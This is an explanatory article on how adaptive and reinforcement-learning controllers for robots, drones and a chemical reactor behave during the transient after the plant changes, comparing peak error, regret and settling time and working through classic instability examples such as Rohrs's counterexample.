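# Performance and safety while a lifelong-learning controller adapts

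## Controllers that keep learning

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and computes the commands that steer it. Examples include an aircraft's autopilot and the software that keeps a walking robot upright. Engineers usually tune a controller once and then leave it unchanged. A lifelong-learning controller keeps adjusting itself while it operates, because parts wear or break and loads change. Even if it performs well before a change and again after adjusting to it, the machine can have an accident in between.

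In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) cut the range of motion of a robot's front-right leg to 0.3 of normal while it was walking forward. The robot was a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged model that weighs about 16 kg and has twelve motorised joints. Under a fixed controller, it typically lost its balance soon afterwards and fell. The adaptive controller used the last 20 time steps of commands and sensor readings to estimate how far each joint could still move, and passed the estimate to a walking program trained in simulation on many altered bodies. The estimate took about 0.4 seconds to settle, after which the robot changed its gait and used the bad leg as a crutch.

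The success rates come from a slightly different test, with ten trials per condition and the restriction in place from the first step. Converting the normalised scores back to counts gives 2 successes in 10 trials for the fixed controller and 8 for the adaptive one. With the range cut to 0.1 of normal, the counts were 0 and 3. Fast identification therefore helps a great deal, but at the harsher setting the robot with the adaptive controller still fell or drove a joint past its speed limit in 7 of 10 trials.

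Other machines take longer to adapt. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, clipped the propeller tips of a small drone and flew it in a figure of eight. It strayed far from the intended path at first, and the error dropped steeply after a single update of the controller. However, an update takes about nine seconds and the drone receives fifty commands a second, so about 450 commands go out before the first correction arrives. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes a worse effect that propeller damage can have, "flyaway" events in which the rotor speeds oscillate rapidly and the drone climbs out of control. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), a robot using its old gait fell in two of the damage cases, one of them the loss of a single leg, before a new gait got it walking again.

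What happens to the machine during those seconds, or during the hours that a slower method would need? Engineers use the term "transient" for the time from a change until the controller has finished adapting to it.

### Plant, state and policy

The plant is the physical system under control, whatever it may be. Its state is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment. For a walking robot these include the angle and speed of every joint and the tilt and velocity of the trunk. An action is what the controller sends to the plant, such as a torque or a target angle for each joint. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller did not choose, such as a gust or a shove. With $s_t$ for the state at time step $t$, $a_t$ for the action and $\eta_t$ for the disturbance, the plant obeys

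$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t ,$$

where the function $f$, the dynamics, holds the physics. Reinforcement learning texts usually write a probability distribution over the next state instead, but the object is the same.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks the action. A controller uses feedback if its policy picks the action from the measured state, $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. Without feedback, the controller plays out a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what the plant does, which seldom keeps an unstable machine upright for long.

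A disturbance such as a gust enters through $\eta_t$ and leaves the plant unchanged once it passes. A change in the plant, such as a seized joint, alters $f$ itself, so a policy that suited the old $f$ no longer fits, even without a disturbance. The two can look much alike in the first few measurements, which is one reason adaptation takes time.

A single joint will serve as an example. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, approximate each joint of a simulated running robot by

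$$\ddot{y} + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot{y} + \omega^2 y = u + \eta ,$$

where $y$ is the joint angle, $u$ the torque divided by the inertia, $\omega$ the joint's natural frequency and $\zeta$ its damping, which is to say its friction. If somebody oils the joint, $\zeta$ drops and the same torque produces a different motion.

### Following a reference model

In adaptive control, the older of the two traditions of learning controllers, a controller changes its own parameters during operation in response to measurements. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the tradition to the autopilots of the 1950s. High-performance aircraft flew in such a wide range of conditions that a controller with constant settings would have confined them to a small part of that range.

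In model-reference adaptive control the designer first writes down a reference model, a small mathematical system that responds to commands in the way the plant ought to. The controller runs the model alongside the plant and feeds both the same command. The difference between the plant's output and the model's is the tracking error, $e = y - y_m$. An adaptation law then adjusts the controller's parameters $\theta$ so as to shrink that error. In its basic form it reads

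$$\dot{\theta}(t) = -k(t)\, e(t)\, \phi(t) ,$$

where $\phi$ collects the signals that the parameters multiply (the command, the angle, the speed) and $k$ sets how fast the parameters move. Suppose the joint overshoots the model, so that $e$ is positive, at a moment when the signal belonging to some parameter is positive too. The law lowers that parameter, and the controller pushes less. The earliest version, the MIT rule of 1958, followed the gradient of the error in much the same spirit and turned out to be capable of instability.

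Vernade and colleagues run the scheme on one joint with $\omega = 1$. The controller applies $u = k_r r + k_y y + k_v \dot{y}$, where $r$ is the commanded angle and $k_r$, $k_y$ and $k_v$ are adjustable gains. The reference model is quick and does not oscillate (frequency 10, damping 1). Halfway through the run, the friction falls from $\zeta = 10$ to $\zeta = 0.1$. To match the model, the coefficient of $\dot{y}$ in the combined system, $2\zeta\omega - k_v$, must equal 20. The ideal $k_v$ therefore changes from 0 to $-19.8$ when the friction falls, while the ideal values of the other two gains do not change.

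One gain has to change, and the adaptation law sets it from the error alone, without a friction measurement. Just after the joint changes, the gains are still the ideal ones for the old joint. The combined system then has a damping ratio of 0.01 instead of the 1 the designer specified, so the joint oscillates until the gain adapts. In the published run, the gains shift rapidly and the joint resumes tracking.

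What licenses the confidence that it will do so is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that never increases while the controller is running. For a target state $s^*$ and a policy $\pi$, it is a function $U$ with

$$U(s^*) = 0, \qquad U(s) > 0 \ \text{ for } s \neq s^*, \qquad U\big(f(s,\pi(s))\big) \le U(s).$$

For a ball in a bowl with some friction, the total energy is such a function. The energy can never rise, so the ball cannot climb out. The designer has to construct a suitable $U$ for a given plant, and Vernade and colleagues remark that much of the adaptive control literature of the past three decades consists of the work of constructing such functions. For an adaptive controller, $U$ is the sum of the tracking error and the distance of the parameters from their ideal values, and the designer chooses the adaptation law so that this sum decreases. The tracking error by itself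 may grow for a time while the sum is falling.

The standard result is that all signals stay bounded and the tracking error tends to zero, though the parameters need not reach their ideal values. The proof's main assumption is that some setting of the gains would make the plant behave like the model. If a robot loses a leg, there may be no such setting.

### Learning from reward

Adaptive control starts with a trajectory to follow, whereas in reinforcement learning the controller receives a number, the reward, after each action and aims to collect as much of it as possible over time. The running robot mentioned above is the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that researchers use as a standard test. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the reward is forward speed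 minus a small penalty for large actions, without specifying how the robot should run.

The long-run worth of a state under a given policy is its value function,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big] \quad \text{from the starting state } s,$$

the expected total of the rewards $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on when the plant starts in $s$ and the policy chooses every action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. Control engineers tend to add up costs and minimise them, which amounts to the same with the sign reversed. A value function measures how well things will go and a Lyapunov function certifies that they will not run away, and in some cases one function can do both jobs.

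Most physical plants have far too many states for anyone to compute $V^\pi$ exactly. Actor-critic methods learn an approximation from experience. The actor is the policy, typically a neural network with parameters $\theta$ that outputs a probability distribution over actions. The critic is a second network, $Q_w(s,a)$, which estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and obeying the policy thereafter. After each step the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with the reward that came in plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and corrects the critic by a fraction of the discrepancy. Then it changes the actor:

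$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; Q_w(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and the critic's estimate scales the step in that direction. In practice, the algorithm first subtracts the average estimate for the state, so actions that are better than average become more likely and those that are worse become less likely.

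This method learns by trial and error, so it must make mistakes to improve. In the experiment of Vernade and colleagues, the learner takes random actions for its first 100 steps and needs about 200,000 steps before the cheetah runs. At fifty commands a second, the rate of the real robot and the drone above, that would take more than an hour. The update does not account for harm to the plant during this time. Vernade and colleagues note that following the gradient does not ensure good behaviour during learning, and that safety properties a designer writes into the reward may still fail while the policy improves. They add that a learner which mostly picks the actions it rates highest will tend to abandon poor actions early.

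### Proofs and simulators

Control theory and reinforcement learning share their mathematics but developed in different settings. Control theory developed on aircraft and industrial plants, where an unstable controller destroys equipment, so a new contribution needed a proof that the closed loop would behave. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that a controller that estimates the plant while steering it is strongly nonlinear even when the plant is simple, which makes the fully optimal design close to intractable. For both reasons, control researchers secured stability first, then worked on accurate estimation, and left optimality for last. Reinforcement learning developed in computer simulations, where researchers can run millions of attempts and simply restart after a fall. They came to judge methods by their scores on shared benchmarks, and those methods have learned gaits that no one could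 have derived by hand. However, a survey table in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a plant model as "none intrinsic".

The division is less sharp than it was, and Vernade and colleagues show on a small scale how the approaches can be combined. They trained a policy on the Half-Cheetah with an actor-critic method, froze it, and halved the damping of all six joints while it ran, as lubrication might. Performance dropped drastically because the policy's torques were suited to the original friction. They then used a frozen policy to choose desired joint angles, which remain right when the damping changes, and a model-reference adaptive controller underneath to reach those angles. The robot then ran well again after the change. However, a real gait involves feet striking the ground,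 which the linear reference model cannot reproduce, so they had to replace the tracking error with a one-step prediction error and keep the adaptation very slow. As a result, the guarantees proved for the linear case no longer apply.

### What "lifelong" adds

In lifelong-learning control, changes keep coming after the controller has recovered from the first. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice in reinforcement learning "train-then-fix": developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when performance has declined. They argue that this only postpones the problem, because hardware ages, seasons change, the controller's own actions alter what it meets next, owners change their goals, and situations arise that were not in the training. They grant that some systems don't need further learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game. Their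 two commercial successes are a code-completion tool and a ride-matching service, where a poor decision causes brief annoyance or a longer wait. For robots, they give evidence only of a need for further learning, since policies trained in simulation often fail on real hardware and the hardware then wears.

Changes also differ in pace. Coursey and colleagues study abrupt ones. Their simulated robots lose or regain a limb every million time steps, and the learning algorithm is notified each time. They chose abrupt changes as the harder case and acknowledge that real change can be gradual and subtle. When a bearing wears a little every day, there is no point at which adaptation is finished, and the controller is always fitted to a slightly less worn plant than the one it is controlling.

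Engineers cannot take a deployed machine back to a laboratory each time it needs to adapt. A simulated robot that falls restarts from its initial position, but Behdin and colleagues point out that a deployed robot can rarely reset its surroundings or return to an earlier situation. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover, which meets unfamiliar terrain and weather while its parts degrade. The rover has to adapt where it is and should not have to relearn terrain it has already crossed. Any damage it suffers while adapting could end the mission.

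## Performance while learning and performance in the long run

Suppose the plant changes at time $t_c$, and let $e(t)$ be the error, the gap between what the plant does and what it ought to do. The transient ends once the error has become small enough to ignore and stays that small. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that the engineer chooses, its length is the settling time

$$T_\varepsilon = \min\{\tau \ge 0 : |e(t)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t \ge t_c + \tau\}.$$

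Transitory performance is how the controller does between $t_c$ and $t_c + T_\varepsilon$, for instance how large the error grew or how often the plant crossed a safety limit. Asymptotic performance is how it does in the limit, which one can express as

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} |e(t)| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e(t)^2\, dt .$$

Altering a finite stretch of the record, however drastically, changes neither limit, so a theorem about the limit does not establish how the system behaves during the transient. In control theory, the usual theorem of this kind establishes asymptotic stability, which means that a plant that starts near its target stays near it and converges to it. Gahlawat, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, regard this property as critically important but insufficient for safety, because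 a robot can enter an unsafe region while it is still collecting the data it learns from. They ask for bounds that also hold during learning.

### A controller that always succeeds in the end

One state variable is enough to see the problem. Take a chemical reactor that heats itself, and let $x$ be the deviation of its temperature from the set point, in tens of degrees, with time in minutes. The hotter the reactor runs, the faster it heats up. The controller cools it in proportion to the deviation, and an adaptation law adjusts the proportion:

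$$\dot{x} = a x + u, \qquad u = -k x, \qquad \dot{k} = g x^2 .$$

The designer does not know $a$. The adaptation gain $g$ sets how fast $k$ changes. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023) analyse this controller for $g = 1$ in *Funnel control*, and the same steps work for any positive $g$.

Substituting $u$ gives $\dot{x} = (a-k)x$, so the deviation grows while $k$ is below $a$ and shrinks once $k$ is above it. An engineer who knew $a$ would set $k$ higher from the start. Without that knowledge, the controller simply raises $k$ for as long as there is any deviation. To see where this leads, differentiate $x^2$:

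$$\frac{d}{dt}x^2 = 2x\dot{x} = 2(a-k)x^2 = \frac{2}{g}(a-k)\,\dot{k} .$$

The right-hand side is the time derivative of $-(k-a)^2/g$. Integrating from the start, where $x = x_0$ and $k = k_0$, gives

$$x^2 = x_0^2 + \frac{(a-k_0)^2 - (k-a)^2}{g} .$$

Since $x^2$ cannot be negative, $(k-a)^2$ cannot exceed $(a-k_0)^2 + g x_0^2$. The gain $k$ is therefore bounded, and because it never decreases, it must converge to a finite value. Its total rise equals $g$ times the integral of $x^2$, so that integral is also finite. Because the deviation $x$ changes at a bounded rate, it cannot keep making excursions of a fixed size without making the integral infinite, so it tends to zero. The argument holds for every value of $a$ and every starting point. The designer needs to know only one thing about the plant, that more cooling lowers the temperature.

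The same identity gives the worst moment. If $k$ starts below $a$, the right-hand side is largest when $k$ passes through $a$, and there

$$x_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{x_0^2 + \frac{(a-k_0)^2}{g}} .$$

For $g = 1$, the path of $x$ plotted against $k$ is part of a semicircle centred on $k = a$. With $a = 3$, $k_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.1$, the deviation climbs from one degree to about thirty ($x \approx 3.0$) in 1.4 minutes, then falls while $k$ continues to rise to about 6.0. With $g = 100$, $x$ peaks at only about 0.32.

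For any temperature the vessel can withstand, some value of $a$ makes the reactor exceed it, even though the proof of convergence still holds for that value. A designer who can put an upper bound on $a$ can choose $g$ to keep the peak below a given limit. A large $g$ has no drawback in this idealised plant, but *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* points out that in practice it introduces high frequencies into the control signal.

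Suppose the first transient dies away with $g = 1$, and a fresh catalyst then raises $a$ from 3 to 10. The gain stands at 6.0, which was more than enough before the change but is now 4 too low, so the deviation grows again and peaks at about 4. The deviation left over from the first transient affects when the new peak arrives but hardly affects its height. The peak arrives after 2.2 minutes if $x$ had fallen to 0.001 when the catalyst changed, and after 4.0 minutes if it had fallen to one millionth. Raising $a$ only to 5 would have caused no peak, because the gain was already above 5.

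A disturbance can make the gain $k$ grow without bound even though the deviation $x$ still tends to zero. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan show this by adding a disturbance that approaches the constant 3 to a plant with $a = 0$. Starting from $x = 1$ and $k = 0$, the solution is $x = (1+t)^{-1/3}$ and $k = 3\big((1+t)^{1/3} - 1\big)$. They consider the unbounded gain impracticable, and keep it bounded by halting the adaptation whenever $|x|$ is below a chosen threshold, but this gives up exact convergence. By their account, the founding work on such controllers, from the early 1980s onwards, dealt with asymptotic performance, except for a 1991 paper by Miller and Davison.

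### Comparing the measures

Control engineers mostly describe a transient by its peak error, its settling time and the sum (or integral) of the squared error. Reinforcement learning researchers more often use regret. Vernade and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t)\big),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy in use at step $t$, $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the plant, and $V(\pi)$ is the value function averaged over the possible starting states. If the plant changes, $\pi^*$ has to change with it. A common variant adds up the costs that the plant actually incurred and subtracts what a fully informed controller would have incurred. The table applies that variant to the reactor with $a = 3$, taking $x^2$ as the cost and, for comparison, a controller that holds $k = 6$ from the start. It also assumes that damage begins at $x = 2$.

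| Measure | $g = 1$ | $g = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Peak deviation | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| Settling time, to within 0.1 (minutes) | 2.73 | 1.15 |
| Integral of squared deviation | 6.00 | 0.062 |
| Regret | 6.00 | 0.060 |
| Time above the damage limit (minutes) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Deviation in the limit | 0 | 0 |

The deviation in the limit does not distinguish the two settings. All the other measures are better with $g = 100$, but they are not interchangeable, since it is easy to construct cases in which they give different rankings.

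Low regret does not guarantee safety unless the regret includes the full harm of a breakage. Suppose one controller makes an error of 3 at the first of nine steps and none afterwards, while another makes an error of 1 at every step. Both have a summed squared error of 9, and so a regret of 9 against a perfect controller. If the plant breaks at an error of 2, the first controller breaks it, while the second stays at half that limit. If the first controller's error were 2.5 instead of 3, it would still break the plant, but its regret would be 6.25, lower than the second controller's.

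Coursey and colleagues built a robot-arm benchmark with an additive cost of this kind. The arm must reach past a coffee mug without tipping it, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, with 90 for a mug lying flat. Ninety steps at a harmless tilt of one degree therefore add up to the same cost as one step with the mug on its side. The episode continues after the mug falls, and in principle the arm can reduce the cost of later steps by standing the mug up again, even though the coffee has already spilled.

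The difference between summed and instantaneous error also appears in theorems. *Adaptive Systems with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2012) studies adaptive controllers that feed the tracking error back into the reference model with a gain $\ell$, and proves two separate bounds:

$$\|e(t)\|^2 \le \kappa_1 \|e(0)\|^2 e^{-(\sigma+2\ell)t/m^2} + \frac{\kappa_2}{\rho}\,\tilde\theta_{\max}^2 , \qquad \int_0^\infty \|e\|^2 dt \le \frac{1}{\sigma+\ell}\Big( m\|e(0)\|^2 + \frac{1}{\rho}\|\tilde\theta(0)\|^2 \Big).$$

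Here $\tilde\theta$ is the distance of the controller's parameters from their ideal values, and the other symbols are design constants. For a fixed $\rho$, raising $\ell$ drives the bound on the summed squared error towards zero, but the bound on the error at a given instant keeps its last term however large $\ell$ becomes. Both are upper bounds, so the actual error may be smaller, but a small bound on the summed squared error does not guarantee a small peak error.

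Regret has a further weakness when nobody can reset the plant. In the formula above, $V(\pi_t)$ rates the policy from the usual starting states. A robot lying on its back may have an excellent policy for walking from an upright start, so its regret stops growing even though it stays on the floor. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) describes a closely related problem in simulation. An agent trained with a common actor-critic method reached a new target speed but fell over as a result, which hampered both its movement and its further learning. The paper argues that standard regret captures this poorly and proposes a long-term regret measured over all of training. Even then, regret that grows more slowly than $T$ implies only that the average loss per step tends to zero as $T$ grows. A bound with explicit constants at a finite $T$ is more informative about the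 transient.

The number of safety violations is the closest measure of what a safety engineer wants to know, but a controller can keep it low by achieving nothing. Coursey and colleagues count the steps on which a simulated robot exceeds a speed limit (3.2096 metres per second for the Half-Cheetah), and they note that a poor policy usually obeys the limit because it is slow. One of their learning algorithms had a low count largely because it had learned so little. Conversely, a controller can earn a high final reward while behaving unsafely. On both of their damaged-robot benchmarks, the algorithm with the highest final reward also had the highest total cost. Final reward also omits earlier performance, because they average it over only the last 20 episodes before each change.

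*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) concludes that no single number can describe a lifelong learner and proposes a suite of measures. For a plant with a known damage limit, the suite should include at least the peak error and some measure of useful work. Without a measure of useful work, a machine that never moves would score best.

### Transients over a lifetime

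If a plant changes once and then stays the same for ever, the long-run average of its error converges to the asymptotic value and the transient drops out. A lifelong-learning controller never gets that far. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, split its error accordingly. They call the stretch between two changes a task. If the expected error at step $n$ of a task is $L_n$ and would settle at $L_\infty$, the average over a task of $N$ steps is

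$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n = L_\infty + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(L_n - L_\infty\big).$$

This average equals the average regret plus a constant, the best error that any setting of the controller could achieve on the task. When the excess errors add up to a finite total $D$, the transient contributes about $D/N$ to the average.

Which controller is better can then depend on how long the tasks last. Suppose one controller has $L_\infty = 1$ and $D = 100$, and another has $L_\infty = 1.5$ and $D = 10$. Their averages are equal at $N = 180$. If changes come more often than that, the second controller has the better average despite its worse limit. Lanzillota and colleagues derive a similar threshold, the critical task duration, for comparing a learner that trains on everything it has met so far with one that starts afresh at each change. Memory can give a head start on a new task, but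 if old and new tasks conflict, it also leads the learner to a compromise between them. Beyond the critical duration, the harm from the compromise outweighs the benefit of the head start. Their analysis assumes that learning would converge if a task lasted long enough, and it covers only average error.

The case for putting transients first in lifelong control rests on three premises, and each can fail for a particular machine.

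The first premise is that changes recur. This is hard to dispute for most machines that work outdoors or under load, because hardware ages and its surroundings vary. The changes need not be abrupt. Suppose that the reactor's $a$ rises by 0.1 a minute, starting when the first transient (with $g = 1$) has brought $x$ back down to 0.1. At that point $k$ exceeds $a$ by 3. For half an hour the margin shrinks and the deviation keeps falling. For the next half hour $a$ is above $k$ and the deviation grows back to 0.1, by which time $k$ is 3 below $a$. The first transient began from these same conditions, and a peak of about 3.1 follows. The gain then rises quickly by about 6, and the cycle repeats roughly once an hour for as long as the wear continues. In a real reactor the peaks would be smaller, because noise would keep $x$ from falling so low and the gain would start to rise sooner. The jump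 from 3 to 5 showed, however, that not every change does harm.

The second premise is that adaptation takes time. A controller that learns from measurements can respond to a change only after the change has affected them. Under the law $\dot{k} = g x^2$, for example, $k$ moves only while there is a deviation. The time needed varies enormously. Coursey and colleagues use a schedule with a change every million steps, and the Half-Cheetah learner of Vernade and colleagues needed 200,000 steps before it could run. A hypothetical machine with both figures would spend a fifth of its operating time in transients. At fifty commands a second, it would face a change about every five and a half hours. The 200,000 steps are for learning from nothing, and a controller that keeps part of what it knew should usually need fewer.

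The argument so far concerns averages, so a good enough later period could make up for a bad transient. The third premise, that some losses cannot be undone, rules this out. A controller can approach its long-run performance only if the plant survives, and pursuing good long-run performance can itself make survival less likely. Vernade and colleagues explain that classical convergence proofs for reinforcement learning typically require the learner to visit every combination of state and action infinitely often. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but some of those combinations would destroy a physical plant.

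*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward converges, in every environment of a given class, to the best obtainable from the situation they have reached. It proves that such an agent must keep trying everything, under an assumption that limits how close to the maximum that reward can stay. The agent is therefore either destroyed or ends up in a position from which it could no longer bring about its own destruction, which the paper calls incapacitation. The theorem concerns agents that must succeed in a very wide class of environments. It does not prevent an engineer who already knows which actions would wreck the machine from excluding them.

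### Three objections

Acting greedily, which means mostly picking the action rated highest, shortens many transients but puts no limit on the peak. This only partly supports the reply that a nearly greedy learner lowers its costs early anyway. Vernade and colleagues add that many reinforcement learning papers report behaviour during learning and rank algorithms by it, even though the algorithms' objective leaves it out. In the reactor, the rate of change of $x^2/2$ is $(a-k)x^2$, and its derivative with respect to $k$ is $-x^2$. The law $\dot{k} = g x^2$ therefore always moves $k$ in the direction that most reduces the growth of the squared deviation, which is about as greedy as an adaptation law can be. With $g = 1$ the deviation still rises thirtyfold, because the starting gain was wrong and correcting it took time. After the plant changes, a greedy policy acts on estimates made for the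 old plant. The simulated robot that fell over while reaching its new target speed was also reducing its cost in the short run.

A second objection is that training in simulation moves the transient out of the real world. This is largely right for learning from nothing, and few engineers would now let a real legged robot learn to walk by falling. Simulation can also greatly shorten later transients. The robot dog of Li and colleagues identified its damaged leg within about 20 commands, while the Half-Cheetah learner needed 200,000 to learn to run. But simulation cannot remove the time needed to find out which change has occurred, and it prepares the controller only for changes that somebody thought to simulate. The frozen Half-Cheetah policy could not handle a change in joint friction. Even the well-prepared robot dog mostly failed at the harsher damage setting, although some of those failures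 may be due to a leg too stiff to walk on rather than a slow response.

The last objection is that changes are too rare to matter, which is correct for a machine that can always recover. If a change occurs every 100 million steps and relearning takes 200,000 steps, transients take up 0.2 per cent of the machine's life, and $D/N$ is negligible. *Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) similarly holds that asymptotic performance on a task is especially important over the long term, and observes that the lifetime average converges to it if it converges at all.

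When a transient can destroy the machine, the risk depends on how many transients occur, not on the share of time they occupy. If, for illustration, each change carries an independent 2 per cent chance of wrecking the machine, the chance of surviving fifty changes is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent, whether they occur within a month or over ten years.

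## Why controllers fail while they adapt

In the reactor, the adaptation law always moved the gain in the right direction but did harm because the correction took too long. Other adaptive controllers move their parameters the wrong way, and some destabilize a plant that a fixed controller would have held steady. Such a controller is brittle, meaning a small departure from the assumptions behind the adaptation causes a large loss. If the plant lags slightly more than the designer expected, a sound fixed controller usually tracks a little worse, while a brittle adaptive one may track well for minutes and then go unstable.

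### Corrections that arrive late

The MIT rule changes a parameter in proportion to the error and to the error's sensitivity to that parameter:

$$\dot\theta = -g\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta} .$$

Annaswamy and Fradkov attribute the adaptive controller's instability to phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. Phase lag is delay expressed as an angle. A sine wave that leaves the plant a quarter of a cycle late has a lag of 90 degrees, and at 180 degrees the wave is inverted.

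A small example shows how lag does the damage. Let the plant delay its input through two stages with a time constant of one second each. Engineers write this as $1/(s+1)^2$, where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. The controller multiplies a constant command $r$ by a gain $\theta$, whose right value is 1. The sensitivity then settles at $r$, and the gain converges only if every root of

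$$s(s+1)^2 + g r^2 = 0$$

has a negative real part, which requires $g r^2 < 2$. With $g = 1$, a command of 1 causes no trouble, but a command of 1.5 sets off an oscillation that grows. The error at any moment reflects the gain of about two seconds earlier. As $\theta$ passes 1 on its way up, the error still shows the old shortfall, so the rule keeps raising the gain. If $g r^2$ is large enough, each overshoot exceeds the one before.

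Raising $g$ shortened the reactor's transient and lowered its peak, but here it causes the instability. Control theorists responded in the 1960s and 1970s by deriving adaptation laws from Lyapunov functions. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule in effect uses only part of such a function, since it includes only the tracking error.

### Rohrs's counterexample

The convergence proofs for the new laws required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which determines how far the plant lags at high frequencies. In the simplest case, the proof requires that the lag never exceed 90 degrees. Real plants have flexible parts, sensors and motors that add more lag at high frequencies, and engineers leave most of this extra lag out of their models to keep the controller manageable.

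Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what that omission can do. Their plant is

$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\; u .$$

The designer knows only about the first factor, a simple lag with a time constant of one second. The second factor is about fifteen times faster and well damped, so an engineer would normally ignore it. The reference model is $3/(s+3)$, and the controller applies $u = k_y y + k_r r$ with two adjustable gains. Without the second factor, $k_y = -1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ would match the model exactly, and any $k_y$ below 0.5 would give a stable loop. With it, a fixed $k_y$ must also be above about $-17.0$ for the loop to be stable.

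The simulation starts from $k_y = -0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$, a stable setting, with both adaptation gains equal to 1. The command is

$$r(t) = 0.3 + 1.85 \sin 16.1 t .$$

At 16.1 radians per second, the true plant lags by 180 degrees. The gains and the output at that frequency grow steadily at first, and then the system goes violently unstable before the 20-second run ends. When this happens, the gains are still well inside the region where the linearised system is stable.

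The inversion explains why $k_r$ grows. The plant's output does not rise and fall with the command as the model's does, so the law raises $k_r$ to drive the plant harder. On a first-order plant this would shrink the error. On the true plant, the extra drive is inverted at the output and enlarges the error, so the law raises $k_r$ again. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second caused no instability. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) give the lag at that frequency as 133 degrees. They also corrected errors that two colleagues had found in the first published simulations.

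Rohrs and colleagues show that, at the frequency of the command, the adaptation mechanism behaves like an amplifier whose strength grows in proportion to time. Instability begins when this strength multiplied by the plant's response exceeds one. A higher adaptation gain makes the strength grow faster, so instability begins sooner.

### Drift and bursts

A designer can keep commands away from a dangerous frequency but can't do the same with disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues found that a lasting disturbance of any frequency, including a constant disturbance, eventually destabilised the controller.

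The constant case is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the command be zero and add a constant $d = 3$ to the plant's output, as a faulty sensor might. The model's output is then zero, so the error equals the measured output, and the adaptation law for $k_y$ becomes

$$\dot k_y = -g\, e^2 , \qquad e \approx \frac{d}{1 - 2k_y} .$$

The gain can only fall, and it keeps falling while any error remains. Integrating from $k_y = -0.65$ to the stability limit of $-17.0$ gives a time to instability of about $7200/(g d^2)$ seconds. For $g = 1$ and $d = 3$, this is 800 seconds. Over that period, the error shrinks from 1.3 to less than 0.09, so an operator watching the output would see the controller improve steadily until it starts to oscillate. With $g = 10$, it takes 80 seconds. The published simulation of this case covers 1,120 seconds, and the output stays quiet for a long time before the instability.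 The formula also agrees with Rohrs and colleagues' finding that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left at the output.

Karl Johan Åström, in a commentary printed with the paper of Rohrs and colleagues, attributed the drift instead to poor excitation, which means that the signals vary too little to reveal the unknown parameters. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but this controller adjusts two. Every pair of gains with $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$ therefore makes the output settle at the right value. Both $(-1,\ 1.5)$ and $(-16,\ 16.5)$ do so, but the second is close to the edge of instability. The error barely differs between the two pairs, so a small disturbance can push the gains along the line.

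Drift of this kind can lead to bursting, in which long quiet stretches alternate with sudden violent oscillations. Each oscillation supplies the missing variation, so the law moves the gains back to sensible values and the oscillation dies out. Without that variation, the drift starts again. In the zero-command example, $k_y$ cannot rise, so the first burst never ends.

### Actuator limits and mistaken estimates

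Actuators have limited force and speed. When the controller commands more than an actuator can deliver, the plant responds less than expected. An adaptation law that doesn't account for the limit then raises the gains as if they had caused the remaining error, which makes the controller command even more.

Suppose the reactor's cooling cannot exceed 6, in the units of its equation. With $a = 3$, once the deviation $x$ is above 2, the reaction heats the reactor faster than the system can cool it, and no value of the gain $k$ can bring the temperature back. With an adaptation gain of 1, $x$ passes 2 when $k$ is only 0.76. The temperature then keeps climbing even though $k$ continues to rise.

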